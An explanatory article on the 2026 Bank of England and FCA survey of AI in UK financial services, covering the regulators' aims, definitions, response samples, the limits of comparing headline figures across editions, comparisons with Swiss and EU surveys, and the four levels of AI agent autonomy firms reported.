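# The 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey of artificial intelligence in UK financial services

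## What is the survey, and why do the regulators run it?

On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth joint survey of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning in UK financial services. The Bank is the UK's central bank, and the FCA regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Bank of England's report, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), combines responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies about the AI they run.

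DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news account of the findings, reports that 86% of responding firms use AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the whole questionnaire, 80% have deployed AI agents, which can take steps towards a goal as well as answer questions, but only 2% have agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. Outside suppliers account for 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the systems they rated most important. The risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale is already high or severe, according to 57% of respondents.

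### The regulators and what they want to know

The Bank of England is best known for setting interest rates and printing banknotes. According to its website, it also supervises payment services such as Visa and runs the core systems that carry large transfers. Two parts of the Bank have a particular interest in AI.

One of the regulators is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises about 1,300 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms. Prudential regulation aims to keep firms sound, so the PRA checks that they have enough money behind them and adequate controls over the risks they take. The Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?* explains that savers trust they will be able to withdraw their money, and people who buy insurance trust that the insurer will pay out. Under *Part 1A The Regulators* of the Financial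 Services and Markets Act 2000, the PRA "is the Bank of England", acting through its Prudential Regulation Committee, so the Bank's survey is also the PRA's.

The other is the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches the financial system as a whole. The Bank of England's *Financial stability* describes the FPC's job as identifying, monitoring and acting against "systemic risks", meaning risks that could damage the system and not just one firm. The FPC publishes its view of these risks twice a year. For example, it is responsible for considering the risk that a hundred banks might all rent their computing from the same company, even if each bank looks healthy to its PRA supervisors.

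The FCA is separate from the Bank. It makes and enforces rules on conduct, which cover whether a firm sells people suitable products, treats them fairly when things go wrong and trades honestly. It also works to reduce financial crime. The PRA supervises a high-street bank's soundness and the FCA supervises its conduct, while many smaller businesses, such as credit brokers and wealth managers, are supervised by the FCA alone. Neither regulator could survey the whole industry by writing only to the firms it supervises.

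The regulators ask about AI because it affects these jobs. In the third edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), they wrote that AI can make it harder to keep firms sound, ensure customers are treated fairly and keep the financial system stable. A model that decides who gets a personal loan could cause problems in all three areas. If it underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank loses money, which concerns the PRA. If it rejects people for reasons unrelated to their ability to repay, the FCA has a conduct problem to deal with. And if thirty lenders have bought the same model, they will all make the same mistake at the same time, and the FPC has to consider the effect on the supply of credit.

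The FPC has recently taken more interest in AI. A month after the survey came out, the committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to stability, and were connecting firms more closely through shared technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee also looked at what might happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. If one agent sells and others sell because the price is falling, a modest move can become a large one. A supervisor who studies one firm at a time would struggle to foresee this, which is a good argument for asking many firms the same questions at once.

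The regulators also run the survey because they want firms to adopt AI, provided they do it safely. In its note on the 2024 edition, the FCA gave three purposes for publishing the results: to show that the regulators are monitoring AI, to improve their collective understanding, and to support "safe and responsible adoption". So the questionnaires have asked about benefits as well as risks, and about whether the regulators' own rules hinder adoption.

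### What the terms mean

Much of the survey consists of counts and percentages, and these depend on what firms thought they were counting.

*Machine learning* is the oldest term in the series. In the first edition, the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), it meant developing models for prediction and pattern recognition with limited human intervention. For example, a bank's program can work out a rule for spotting stolen cards from past transactions, some honest and some fraudulent, and apply it to new ones. For the second edition, the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), the regulators excluded simple linear regression, the standard statistical method of fitting a line to data. A regression counted only if it used certain techniques to select, shrink or combine its inputs. An insurer's regression for predicting claims would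 count if the software chose which of two hundred inputs to keep, but not if it was an ordinary regression on a driver's age and mileage.

The 2024 survey defined *artificial intelligence* broadly, as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines", including computer systems that can learn, make decisions, solve problems or do other tasks that once needed a person. This covers much more than chatbots. The most common type of model firms reported in 2024 was gradient boosting, at 32% of all uses. It adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and lenders can use it to score loan applications. Transformers, the kind of model behind chatbots, came second with 10%. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) reproduces the invitation to the 2026 survey for clients of the law firm Burges Salmon. The invitation covered AI and machine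 learning together, and explicitly included foundation models, generative AI and agentic AI.

*Generative AI* produces content such as text, computer code and images. A bank employee who asks an AI assistant to summarise a loan agreement is using it. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that firms adapt to many tasks, so the model that summarised the loan agreement may also answer staff questions about parental leave and help the bank's programmers write code. Most generative AI in business runs on foundation models, and people often use the terms interchangeably. However, the regulators counted foundation models in 2024 (17% of uses) and generative AI in 2026 (56% of systems), so the two figures do not show a trend.

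An *AI agent* can take steps towards a goal with some independence. If a customer does not recognise a card payment, a chatbot can explain how to dispute it, while an agent could look up the payment, check the merchant, fill in the dispute form and, if the bank allows it, make the refund. The 2026 survey added questions about how much firms allow agents to do, and the regulators sorted the answers into four levels of autonomy.

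Firms counted AI systems in 2026, "use cases" in 2024 and "applications" in 2022. The 2022 report defines its unit in the most detail. An application was the entire system, from data collection through the model or models to deployment and the computers it ran on. Firms were to list two applications separately if they served different business purposes or differed significantly in their set-up. A fraud detector containing three models was therefore one application, while a single model used for both fraud detection and marketing was two. Such counts do not measure scale, since a writing assistant for 40,000 employees and a forecasting tool for two analysts might each add one to a bank's total.

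*Materiality*, a firm's own rating of how much a given use of AI matters, partly makes up for this. Under the 2024 definition, a firm could consider the money involved or the number of customers a model applies to, as well as the model's purpose, its weight in business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. A model that prices every home-insurance policy a company sells would probably rate high, and a tool that tidies up meeting notes would rate low. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that firms gave high ratings to only about 7% of systems in 2026, so the 53% in the headline is a share of a small group.

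A *third-party system* is one where an outside supplier did most of the development or most of the deployment, such as a customer-service chatbot that a bank buys ready-made. The regulators acknowledged in 2022 that the line between internal and third-party systems was blurring, since firms were combining their own work with outside data, software and cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet). A bank that writes its own credit model, trains it on data from a credit reference agency and runs it on a rented cloud has an internal system under this definition. The share of third-party systems is therefore a low estimate of how much firms rely on outsiders.

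### How the series began

The Bank and the FCA ran the first survey in 2019 and published it on 16 October of that year. They wanted to know how firms were using machine learning, and the FCA expected the results, in its *Machine learning in UK financial services*, to help identify policy questions. Two thirds of respondents were already using machine learning in some form. Respondents thought it did not necessarily create new risks but could amplify existing ones if firms' checks failed to keep up. They did not see regulation as a barrier, though some wanted more guidance on how existing rules applied to machine learning.

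That request led to the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum. According to A-Team Insight's *BoE and FCA Plan Report on Impact of AI in Financial Services*, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank, announced the forum in 2019, and the pandemic delayed its first meeting until October 2020. The forum held four quarterly meetings and a series of workshops, where the regulators and people from private firms discussed the obstacles to using AI and ways of handling its risks. It published its final report on 17 February 2022. Regulation Tomorrow's *The AI Public-Private Forum final report* (2022) noted the conclusion that what "good" looks like can differ from one situation to the next.

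The second survey followed on 11 October 2022, the same month as a discussion paper from the regulators on AI and machine learning. The survey ended with case studies of typical uses, such as insurance pricing, credit decisions and fraud prevention. Respondents' views on regulation had changed since 2019. Almost half now said that PRA or FCA rules constrained their use of machine learning, and a quarter blamed a lack of clarity in the rules. The two groups of respondents were not the same, so the change may partly reflect who answered, but regulators would want to know about these constraints either way.

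OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks later. In the third edition, published on 21 November 2024, the regulators replaced "machine learning" in the title with "artificial intelligence" and added questions about generative AI. They also reported that about 55% of AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 report also gives a figure of 2%, for agents with broad autonomy, but the two aren't comparable because the 2026 figure is a share of firms rather than of uses.

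The survey has run every two years since its second edition, which came three years after the first. In April 2026 the Bank and the PRA wrote to the chancellor and other ministers about their plans for AI, in reply to a request of 28 January. They listed the next "biennial" survey among the year's work, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The questionnaire opened in July and closed on 31 July, and the results came out less than three months later. The main addition was a detailed set of questions on agents.

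### What kind of document it is

Participation in the 2026 survey was voluntary. In earlier reports, the regulators anonymised the answers and grouped firms by sector. For example, the 2024 report says that 95% of responding insurers used AI, without identifying how any individual insurer used it.

The report creates no obligations. Regulators set rules and supervisory expectations through other channels, such as the model risk management principles that the PRA introduced for banks in 2023. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes those principles as neutral about technology but written with AI in mind. The survey is also not an inspection. When PRA supervisors want to examine a bank's models, they raise it with that bank, and the PRA has made AI a priority for those conversations this year.

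The survey consists of firms' descriptions of themselves, written for their regulators. DIGIT reported that the Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a comprehensive assessment. In 2026, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire reported having firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. This is good evidence that nearly all of those firms have such documents, but very little evidence about whether anyone follows them.

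## Who answered, and can the figures be compared with earlier years?

The Bank and the FCA received responses from 196 firms in 2026, more than in any earlier edition. According to DIGIT, 105 of those firms completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions on agents. Most of the detailed results are therefore based on 105 firms, and some on fewer. For example, only 48 firms answered a question about suppliers' updates to AI systems.

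The 86% of respondents that use AI are 168 or 169 of the 196 firms, and the 80% that have deployed agents are 84 of the 105. In a group of 105, each firm accounts for about one percentage point. The 2% with broadly autonomous agents are therefore two firms, and one more would have raised the figure to 3%. In a group of 48, each firm accounts for about two points.

The 84 firms with agents make up 43% of all 196 respondents. Some of the 91 firms that did not complete the full survey surely have agents too, but the share is probably smaller than among those that did, since a firm that does little with AI has little reason to complete a long questionnaire about it. Headlines tend to omit these distinctions. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), an article on the trade news site FOW, applies the 86% figure for respondents to UK financial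 firms in general in its title.

### How firms came to take part

DIGIT names the main types of firm that responded in 2026 but does not give numbers for each. Berchem published an open invitation with a link to the questionnaire and encouraged all firms to fill it in, so a firm apparently did not need to be on a list drawn up by the regulators. This makes a response rate hard to calculate, because nobody knows how many firms saw the link but did not respond.

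The regulators chose firms differently in 2022. According to the Bank of England, it and the FCA drew up separate lists. The Bank approached 73 firms: 48 that both the PRA and the FCA regulate, 17 that were applying to the PRA for permission to take deposits, and eight financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses. It wanted to include every type of firm it regulates and a significant share of those firms. It also picked several firms with small market shares because it considered them advanced in machine learning and wanted an early view of possible developments. The FCA approached 95 firms from 20 sectors, including crowdfunders, motor finance companies and stock exchanges, and went back to firms that had answered in 2019.

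In 2022, 51 of the Bank's 73 firms replied (70%), but only 20 of the FCA's 95 did (21%). Firms on the FCA's list were 57% of those asked but 28% of those that answered. The report does not explain the gap, though banks in regular contact with their PRA supervisors may be less likely to ignore a questionnaire than credit brokers are. The results lean towards large firms and the kinds of firm the Bank oversees, and no small fintech company or start-up replied. The report warns that the findings "should not be seen as representative" of all types of firms or of the whole industry.

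The regulators gave a similar warning in 2019, when they sent the survey to almost 300 firms and received 106 responses. The Bank of England wrote then that the findings could not be considered "statistically representative" of the UK financial system. Out-Law News, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, noted that the regulators called their results just a "snapshot" of adoption.

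For 2024, the Bank of England gave the number of replies, 118, but not the number of firms asked. UK banks sent 50 of the replies, insurers 19 and international banks 18. The remaining 31 came from all other kinds of firm, including non-bank lenders, asset managers, payment companies, exchanges and credit reference agencies. The authors thanked "the supervisors of surveyed firms" for their support, which suggests that supervisors encouraged at least some firms to reply.

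| Edition | Firms asked | Replies | Headline figure | What the figure counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost 300 | 106 (over a third) | 67% | Firms using machine learning "in some form" |
| 2022 | 168 | 71 (42%) | 72% | Firms using or developing machine learning |
| 2024 | Not given | 118 | 75% | Firms using AI |
| 2026 | Open invitation | 196, including 105 full surveys | 86% | Firms using AI |

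### Why the headline figures are not one series

The regulators changed what they counted between surveys, so the headline figures for AI use, which rose from 67% to 72%, 75% and then 86%, are not directly comparable.

The 72% figure for 2022 is the hardest to compare with later years. It is the share of firms "using or developing" machine learning, 51 out of 71, so it includes firms that had not yet put anything to use. In the 2024 report, the regulators split it into 58% of firms that had been using the technology in 2022 and 14% that had been planning to. DIGIT gives 58% as the 2022 figure in its account of the new survey, so that account and the original 2022 report give different figures for the same 71 firms. Replacing 72% with 58% changes the increase between 2022 and 2024 from three percentage points to 17.

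The restated figure of 58% is hard to reconcile with the two thirds reported in 2019. A section heading in the Bank of England's full report for that year describes machine learning as "already being used live by the majority of respondents". If both figures count users, the use of machine learning fell from 67% to 58% in three years. Firms are unlikely to have been giving it up. Different firms answered the two surveys, and the 2019 figure, which covered use "in some form", may have included pilots and experiments. The 2022 report put 44% of the applications from 2019 at a stage before deployment, compared with 10% in 2022, although the question had changed somewhat.

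The change from machine learning to the broader term AI also makes the figures harder to compare. The 2024 report lists linear models among the kinds that firms said they used. A small insurer whose only model was an ordinary regression would therefore not have counted as a user in 2022, but could have called itself one in 2024 with the same model. By 2026 a firm might qualify because its office software included an AI assistant. The 2024 report describes the 58% from 2022 as the share of firms "using AI", although the 2022 questionnaire asked about machine learning.

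The 75% and 86% figures are the most comparable because both measure the share of firms that currently use AI. Even so, according to DIGIT, the regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and survey scope limit direct comparisons.

### What if the samples had been random?

Suppose that the regulators had put the name of every UK financial firm into a hat, drawn 118 in 2024 and 196 in 2026, and received an answer from every firm they drew. The two samples would differ a little by chance, even if nothing had changed in the industry. Statisticians estimate the size of such differences from the share in each sample, *p*, and the number of firms in it, *n*. Each sample contributes *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of the sum is the standard error of the difference:

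√(0.86 × 0.14 / 196 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 118) ≈ 0.047

The standard error is 4.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin, 1.96 times that, is about 9 points. The rise from 75% to 86% would then be 11 points, give or take 9, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. A statistician would conclude that AI use had probably risen, perhaps by only a little.

This margin covers only the error that arises when chance decides which firms are in the sample, and neither sample was random. In 2022 the regulators chose which firms to ask, and those firms chose whether to answer. In 2026 the invitation was open, so the firms largely selected themselves.

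Such choices can distort a result badly. If half of all firms use AI, and those firms are three times as likely as others to answer a survey about it, three quarters of the replies will come from AI users. Collecting two thousand replies this way would make the margin of error much narrower, but the estimate would still be about three quarters instead of half.

The 2022 report acknowledged that firms may be more likely to respond if they already use or are developing machine learning. This is plausible, because many respondents that did not use machine learning said it was not a priority given the size, scope or focus of their business, and such firms have little to gain from answering a voluntary questionnaire about it. Of the 168 firms asked in 2022, 51 were using or developing machine learning and 97 did not respond. The share among all 168 could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if none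 of the 97 were using or developing it, to 88%, if all of them were.

If the same kinds of firm volunteer every time, each figure may be too high by a similar amount, and the change between them may still be about right. That argument is weaker because the regulators did not recruit firms in the same way each time. An open link might have attracted enthusiasts, or small firms that neither regulator would have thought to list. Letting firms answer only part of the questionnaire might also have brought in some with little AI to report. Some of these effects would raise the figures and others would lower them, and the headline figures cannot show which were stronger.

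### What if the mix of firms changed?

A change in which firms answer can raise the overall share using AI even when no firm changes what it does, because use varied widely between sectors in 2024. That year, 95% of the 19 insurers and 94% of the 18 international banks used AI, a combined 35 of 37 firms. About two thirds of the other 81 respondents did. Financial market infrastructures and similar firms had the lowest share, at 57%.

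If the 2024 sample had included 37 more firms, again 19 insurers and 18 international banks, and 35 of them had used AI, about 124 of the 155 respondents would have been users. The headline figure would have been 80% instead of 75%. The added firms alone would have produced almost half of the 11-point rise, without any firm newly adopting AI.

The 2026 survey had 78 more respondents than the 2024 one. If all 118 firms from 2024 had answered again exactly as before, and all 78 newcomers used AI, the share using AI would have been 85%, one point below the published figure. Newcomers could therefore account for nearly all of the rise, although such an extreme case is unlikely.

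The new respondents could also have hidden part of the rise in AI use. If many were payment companies, small lenders and other firms that tend to use less AI, use among the 2024 respondents may have risen by more than 11 points. With the number of respondents and the share using AI in each sector, anyone could easily recalculate the 2026 total using the 2024 mix of sectors. This would remove the effect of a change in sectors, but not of a change in how large the firms were or how keen they were on AI. Following the firms that answered both surveys would be better still. The FCA invited its 2019 respondents back in 2022, but the 2022 report compares all respondents from each year, not just those that answered both times.

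The mix of firms responding affects percentages of AI systems even more, because ten firms reported 43% of all the systems in the 2026 survey, as Wraight notes. Those percentages could shift noticeably if a couple of large banks joined or dropped out.

Firms' earlier plans give some reason to think the growth is real. In 2022, 58% of firms were using the technology and another 14% planned to, a total of 72%. In 2024, 75% of respondents were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years, a total of 85%. In 2026, 86% were using it. This is modest evidence, because the firms surveyed were not all the same and the definitions changed, but it is what we would expect if firms were mostly carrying out their plans. AI use among UK financial firms has very probably risen since 2024, but the 11-point increase is a poor measure of how much.

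### Can firms' answers be taken at face value?

Self-reporting would be a problem even with a perfect sample. The published results are anonymous, but firms submit their answers to the Bank and the FCA, which can investigate and fine them.

When the regulators ask whether a firm has an AI policy or tests its models, some firms are likely to answer yes in doubtful cases because yes is the respectable answer. Firms may also understate how much an agent can do without human approval, because it is safer to sound cautious. For example, a bank could truthfully report that a person makes the decision even if its staff approve hundreds of an agent's proposals and barely read them.

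It is harder to guess whether firms over-report or under-report using AI at all. The regulators have said that they want to support safe adoption, so firms need not be embarrassed to say yes, and some managers will want their firm to look modern. But firms may not know about all the AI they have. In 2024, respondents named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over the next three years. If an update added a machine-learning component to an insurer's claims software and nobody there noticed, the insurer would leave it out of its answers. So the 86% could understate AI use among the firms that replied and still overstate it for the industry as a whole.

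Some answers depend on which systems a firm decides to count. In 2024, for example, international banks answered for their UK operations only. If a bank builds and runs a fraud model in New York but applies it to payments in London, one employee might count it and another might not. The bank's answer can therefore change if someone else fills in the form two years later, even if its systems haven't changed.

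### Which comparisons hold up best?

Comparing answers within the 2026 survey avoids many of these problems. DIGIT reports that 80% of the full-survey respondents use agents for decision support, while 46% have agents that carry out actions within rules set in advance. The same 105 firms gave both answers in the same month, so a change in the sample or the definition of AI can't explain the difference. If the survey attracted too many enthusiasts, both figures are probably too high, but their order is unlikely to be wrong. The difference amounts to 36 firms, so it would disappear only if a great many firms had answered incorrectly. We can also compare firms' ratings of a risk today with their ratings of it for the next few years, as long as we read the later ratings as forecasts.

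Small differences are less reliable, even within one year. Among 105 firms, a difference of three percentage points is about three firms, and could arise because three people read a question differently.

Subtracting the 80% of firms that have agents from the 86% that use AI doesn't give the share that use AI without agents, because the two figures have different bases. The 86% describes 196 firms and the 80% describes 105. Among those 105, the share using AI could be well above 86%, so firms with AI but no agents may be much more common than the 6% that the subtraction gives.

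## How widely is AI used, and for what?

The survey found that 86% of respondents use AI, counting any firm with at least one AI system. To learn how extensively firms use AI, the regulators also asked how many systems they had, what kind they were, which part of the business they belonged to and how important they were.

### How many systems do firms have?

According to Wraight, almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems in 2026, and the ten firms with the most systems had 43% of the total. If all 168 or 169 firms that use AI listed their systems, those ten had, on average, about twelve times as many as the others.

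The ten are probably large banks. In 2024 the Bank of England reported a median of nine use cases overall, but 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international ones. "Large" meant the PRA's top category, for firms whose failure could very significantly disrupt the UK financial system. A bank of that size can use separate models for cards, mortgages, business loans and perhaps trading, while a company that only makes car loans has fewer uses for them.

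Because a few firms have so many of the systems, it matters whether a percentage is "of firms" or "of systems". A small lender with one chatbot counts as much as a high-street bank in a percentage of firms, while a bank with 300 systems counts as much as 50 lenders with six each in a percentage of systems. The regulators reported that 56% of all systems were generative AI. If the share at the ten biggest users were 80%, the share at all the other firms would be only 38%, and 56% would not be typical of either group.

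Firms surveyed in 2024 expected the median number of AI use cases to rise from 9 to 21 within three years. They also expected the share of firms using AI that had ten or fewer use cases to fall from 56% to 31%. At the time, 10% had more than 50 use cases, and nearly a quarter expected to.

The 2026 survey came about two years into that period, so it provides a partial check on the forecast. If firms had moved steadily towards the forecast, the median number of systems among AI users would have reached about 17 by now, and about 39% of AI users would have ten or fewer. If the share with ten or fewer is actually almost half, the median is only slightly above ten, and firms are well behind their own forecast.

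However, this depends on whether "almost half" is a share of AI users, as the 56% in 2024 was, or of all 196 respondents. Wraight's wording fits either reading. If it is a share of all respondents, it includes 27 or 28 firms that don't use AI. Without them, the share among AI users would be about 40%, almost exactly on the forecast path. Small firms new to the survey, with two or three systems each, may also have pulled the median down.

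### How much of it is generative AI?

Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026, according to DIGIT. The closest 2024 figure is for foundation models, which made up 17% of use cases. The two categories overlap heavily but are not the same.

An assistant that drafts emails is usually generative AI built on a foundation model. But an insurer could use a foundation model to sort complaints by subject, which is not generative AI because the model only assigns labels. A bank could also use generative AI without a foundation model, by training its own small model to generate realistic card transactions for testing its fraud software.

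The way firms counted may matter as much as the definitions. In 2024, the regulators asked for the number of foundation model use cases in each business area. A bank with six departments using the same writing assistant might have listed six use cases in 2024 and one system in 2026.

Even the figures within the 2024 report are hard to reconcile. Transformers were 10% of use cases and foundation models were 17%, although nearly all foundation models are transformers. Firms that had bought a foundation model may have listed it under "third-party or proprietary models", another of the model types, rather than as a transformer.

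Even so, the share of generative AI has almost certainly risen a lot. Otherwise, firms would have had a large number of generative systems in 2024 that they did not count as foundation models, which is unlikely because most generative AI in business runs on such models.

### Which parts of the business use AI?

Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems in 2026, up from about 22% of use cases in 2024. No other business area had more than 11% in 2026. Operations and IT also had the largest share in 2024, followed by retail banking with 11% and general insurance with 10%.

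Operations and IT is the work that keeps a firm running, such as maintaining software, processing paperwork and resetting employees' passwords. Much of it involves text or code, which generative AI handles well. In 2024, operations and IT accounted for about 30% of foundation model use cases, compared with 22% of all AI use cases. If firms have mostly added generative AI since then, and added it where they were already using it, we would expect operations and IT's share of all use cases to grow.

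Foundation models made up the largest proportion of AI in two other areas that deal mainly in documents, at 29% of the models in legal departments and 28% of the use cases in human resources. A lawyer might use one to find unusual clauses in a contract.

The 2024 survey also asked what firms used AI for, and here each firm counted once:

| Purpose | Respondents using AI for it in 2024 | Further respondents expecting to within three years |
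|---|---|---|
| Optimising internal processes | 41% | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 37% | Not among the four largest increases |
| Fraud detection | 33% | 31% |
| Customer support, including chatbots | Not among the top three | 36% |
| Regulatory compliance and reporting | Not among the top three | 32% |

Three quarters of respondents used AI, but even the most common purpose was shared by fewer than half of them. If firms keep to their plans, 72% will be using AI for internal processes and 64% against fraud by late 2027.

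A purpose can be common among firms but account for few AI systems. A bank may need only one or two models to check card payments for fraud, and those models may examine every payment its customers make. If the same bank has a dozen small tools for its programmers, counting systems makes programming look like the larger use of AI.

In 2024, firms also scored the benefits of AI from 1 to 5. They gave the highest scores to data and analytical insights, combating fraud and money laundering, and cybersecurity. They expected the benefits to operational efficiency, productivity and costs to grow most over the next three years. The growth in operations and IT since then suggests that firms have been pursuing those gains, but it is not evidence that they have achieved them.

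### Why did the share of high-materiality systems fall?

In 2024, firms rated 62% of their use cases as low materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. In 2026, they rated about 7% of systems as high, although Wraight reports that there were more high-materiality systems than in 2024.

Both can be true only if the total grew a great deal. Write *N* for the total number reported in each year. Since the number of high-materiality systems went up,

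0.07 × *N*₂₀₂₆ > 0.16 × *N*₂₀₂₄

and so *N*₂₀₂₆ / *N*₂₀₂₄ must be greater than 16/7, or about 2.3. The published percentages are rounded. If the true shares were 15.5% and 7.5%, the ratio would be 2.07, so the total more than doubled even in that case.

For example, if firms had reported 1,000 use cases in 2024, 160 would have been high materiality. If that number had stayed the same and made up 7% of the total in 2026, the total would be nearly 2,300. If it had instead risen by half, to 240, the total would be more than 3,400, and about 97% of the added use cases would be rated medium or low.

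The typical firm did not necessarily double its use of AI, because more firms answered the survey in 2026. About 88 respondents used AI in 2024 and about 168 did in 2026, or 1.9 times as many. If all of them listed their systems, the average number of systems per firm using AI must have risen by about 20%, or by 9% with the least favourable rounding. But if the 2026 counts came only from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, the average must have almost doubled. These are minimums, and would be higher if the number of high-materiality systems rose by more than a few.

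The share may have fallen because firms have added many generative tools of little importance. The 2024 results offer some support for this. Firms that year gave a high rating to 12% of foundation model use cases, compared with 16% of all use cases, which implies about 17% for the rest.

But a change in the mix can't account for the whole fall. If we treat foundation models and generative AI as the same thing and apply the 2024 rates to the 2026 mix, the high-materiality share comes out at about 14%, twice the actual figure. At those rates, the non-generative systems, which are 44% of the total, would alone bring the share to about 7%. So either firms rate almost no generative systems as high-materiality, or they now give that rating to a smaller share of their other AI as well.

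The second is more likely, for several possible reasons. Firms new to the survey may run less important systems, or be less inclined to call a system important. Firms may have reported several important use cases as one system in 2026. They may also have become used to AI, and now give a medium rating to a model that seemed critical in 2024. In 2024, high ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, while low and medium ratings were most common in operations and IT. Growth in operations and IT would have lowered the overall share of high ratings even if every existing rating had stayed the same.

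Because the total grew so much, a type of AI can make up a smaller share of it and still have grown in number. The number of systems in operations and IT must have risen to at least 2.8 times its 2024 level. AI other than generative AI fell from roughly 83% of the total to 44%, but its number probably rose too. For every 100 systems in 2024 there were at least 207 in 2026, and 44% of 207 is more than 83% of 100. Firms as a group therefore do not seem to have been replacing their older models with generative AI. The average firm could still have fewer older models than before, because the 2026 total covers nearly twice as many firms that use AI.

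### How does this compare with other countries?

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA, 2025) ran a similar survey of around 400 banks, insurers, fund managers and other licensed institutions between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025. About half used AI or were developing their first applications, and another quarter intended to use AI within three years.

The UK regulators published their 75% figure days before FINMA began its survey. The UK figure counts only firms already using AI, whereas the Swiss half includes firms that were still developing their first application, so the gap would be wider than 25 points on a common definition. Part of the gap, and perhaps most of it, could come from the kinds of firm that answered rather than from slower Swiss adoption. In 2024, 68 of the 118 UK respondents were banks, while FINMA's survey included insurance intermediaries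 and managers of collective assets, many of which are small businesses. FINMA found that larger companies tended to use more applications.

Swiss institutions had an average of around five applications in use and nine in development. The UK median of nine applications in use was already higher in 2024, even though a few heavy users usually make the average higher than the median. Of the Swiss institutions that used AI, 91% used generative AI. This can't be compared with the UK's 56%, which is a share of systems rather than firms. A firm with nine fraud models and one generative AI chatbot would count fully towards the Swiss figure, but only one of its ten systems would count towards the UK figure.

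The Swiss figures are now almost two years old, and the share using AI has probably risen well above half since then. Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* ("FINMA warns the financial centre about AI risks", 2026), a Swiss news article, reports that FINMA described AI systems as long established in the financial sector in its annual risk report of December 2026.

The EU's insurance regulator, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), announced a survey of insurers that would cover only generative AI, partly to keep the survey simple and partly because the technology has unusual characteristics (EIOPA, 2025). It received answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries. They collect an estimated 80% of EU insurance premiums, according to iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the findings. That is much better coverage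 than any of the UK surveys can demonstrate, although insurers with 80% of premiums may be a far smaller share of companies.

The law firm DLA Piper's note *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% of the EU insurers surveyed had implemented generative AI and a further 23% planned to within three years. In the UK, 95% of the insurers that answered in 2024 used AI, but that figure covers any kind of AI. An insurer that priced its policies with gradient boosting and had no generative tools would therefore count towards the UK figure but not the EU one. The EU figure also overstates established use, because most of the insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing whether an idea worked before relying on it (EIOPA, 2026).

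The European insurers mostly used generative AI internally, as UK firms seem to. Internal tools, such as software that extracts data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of reported uses. The other 36% were customer-facing tools such as chatbots. The 64% isn't directly comparable with the 31% of UK systems in operations and IT, because EIOPA's category is broader. It includes assistants for underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price, whereas a UK insurer might well list such an assistant under general insurance.

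## What are AI agents allowed to do?

Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 84 (80%) had deployed AI agents by summer 2026. DIGIT reports that another 14%, about 15 firms, planned to introduce them within 12 months. If they all do, about six of the 105 will be without agents by summer 2027.

The research firm Gartner predicted at the end of 2025 that 40% of all financial firms would use agents by the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The survey's 80% is twice that, but it comes from the firms willing to fill in a long questionnaire about AI. The same 84 firms are 43% of everyone who responded, which is close to Gartner's number.

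A firm counts towards the 80% if it has even one agent, and that agent might do very little. The regulators therefore also asked how much independence firms give their agents.

### The four levels of autonomy

Suppose a customer tells her bank that she doesn't recognise a £45 card payment to an online shop. The bank could give an agent any of four levels of autonomy in handling her complaint.

The lowest level is *decision support*. The agent looks up the payment, compares it with her past purchases, checks whether other customers have complained about the same shop, and recommends a refund. An employee reads the recommendation and decides. Among full-survey respondents, 80% have an agent at this level, the same share as have any agent at all, so nearly every firm that uses agents must have at least one that only makes recommendations.

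At the second level, *constrained execution*, the agent acts within rules that the firm set in advance. The bank might allow refunds of up to £50 to customers who have made no other claim that year. The £45 payment qualifies, so the agent refunds it without an employee reviewing the case. The agent would have to pass a £60 claim to an employee. Forty-six percent of the firms have agents that work like this.

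*Conditional autonomy* means that the agent acts on its own but needs a person's approval for certain actions. It might plan its own investigation, write to the shop, cancel the customer's card and order a new one, then wait for an employee to approve the refund. 22% of the firms have such agents.

Only 2% have agents with *broad autonomy*, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. Such an agent might spot the unusual payment before the customer does, block the card, refund the £45 and reclaim the money from the shop's bank. Employees might check a sample of its cases at the end of the month.

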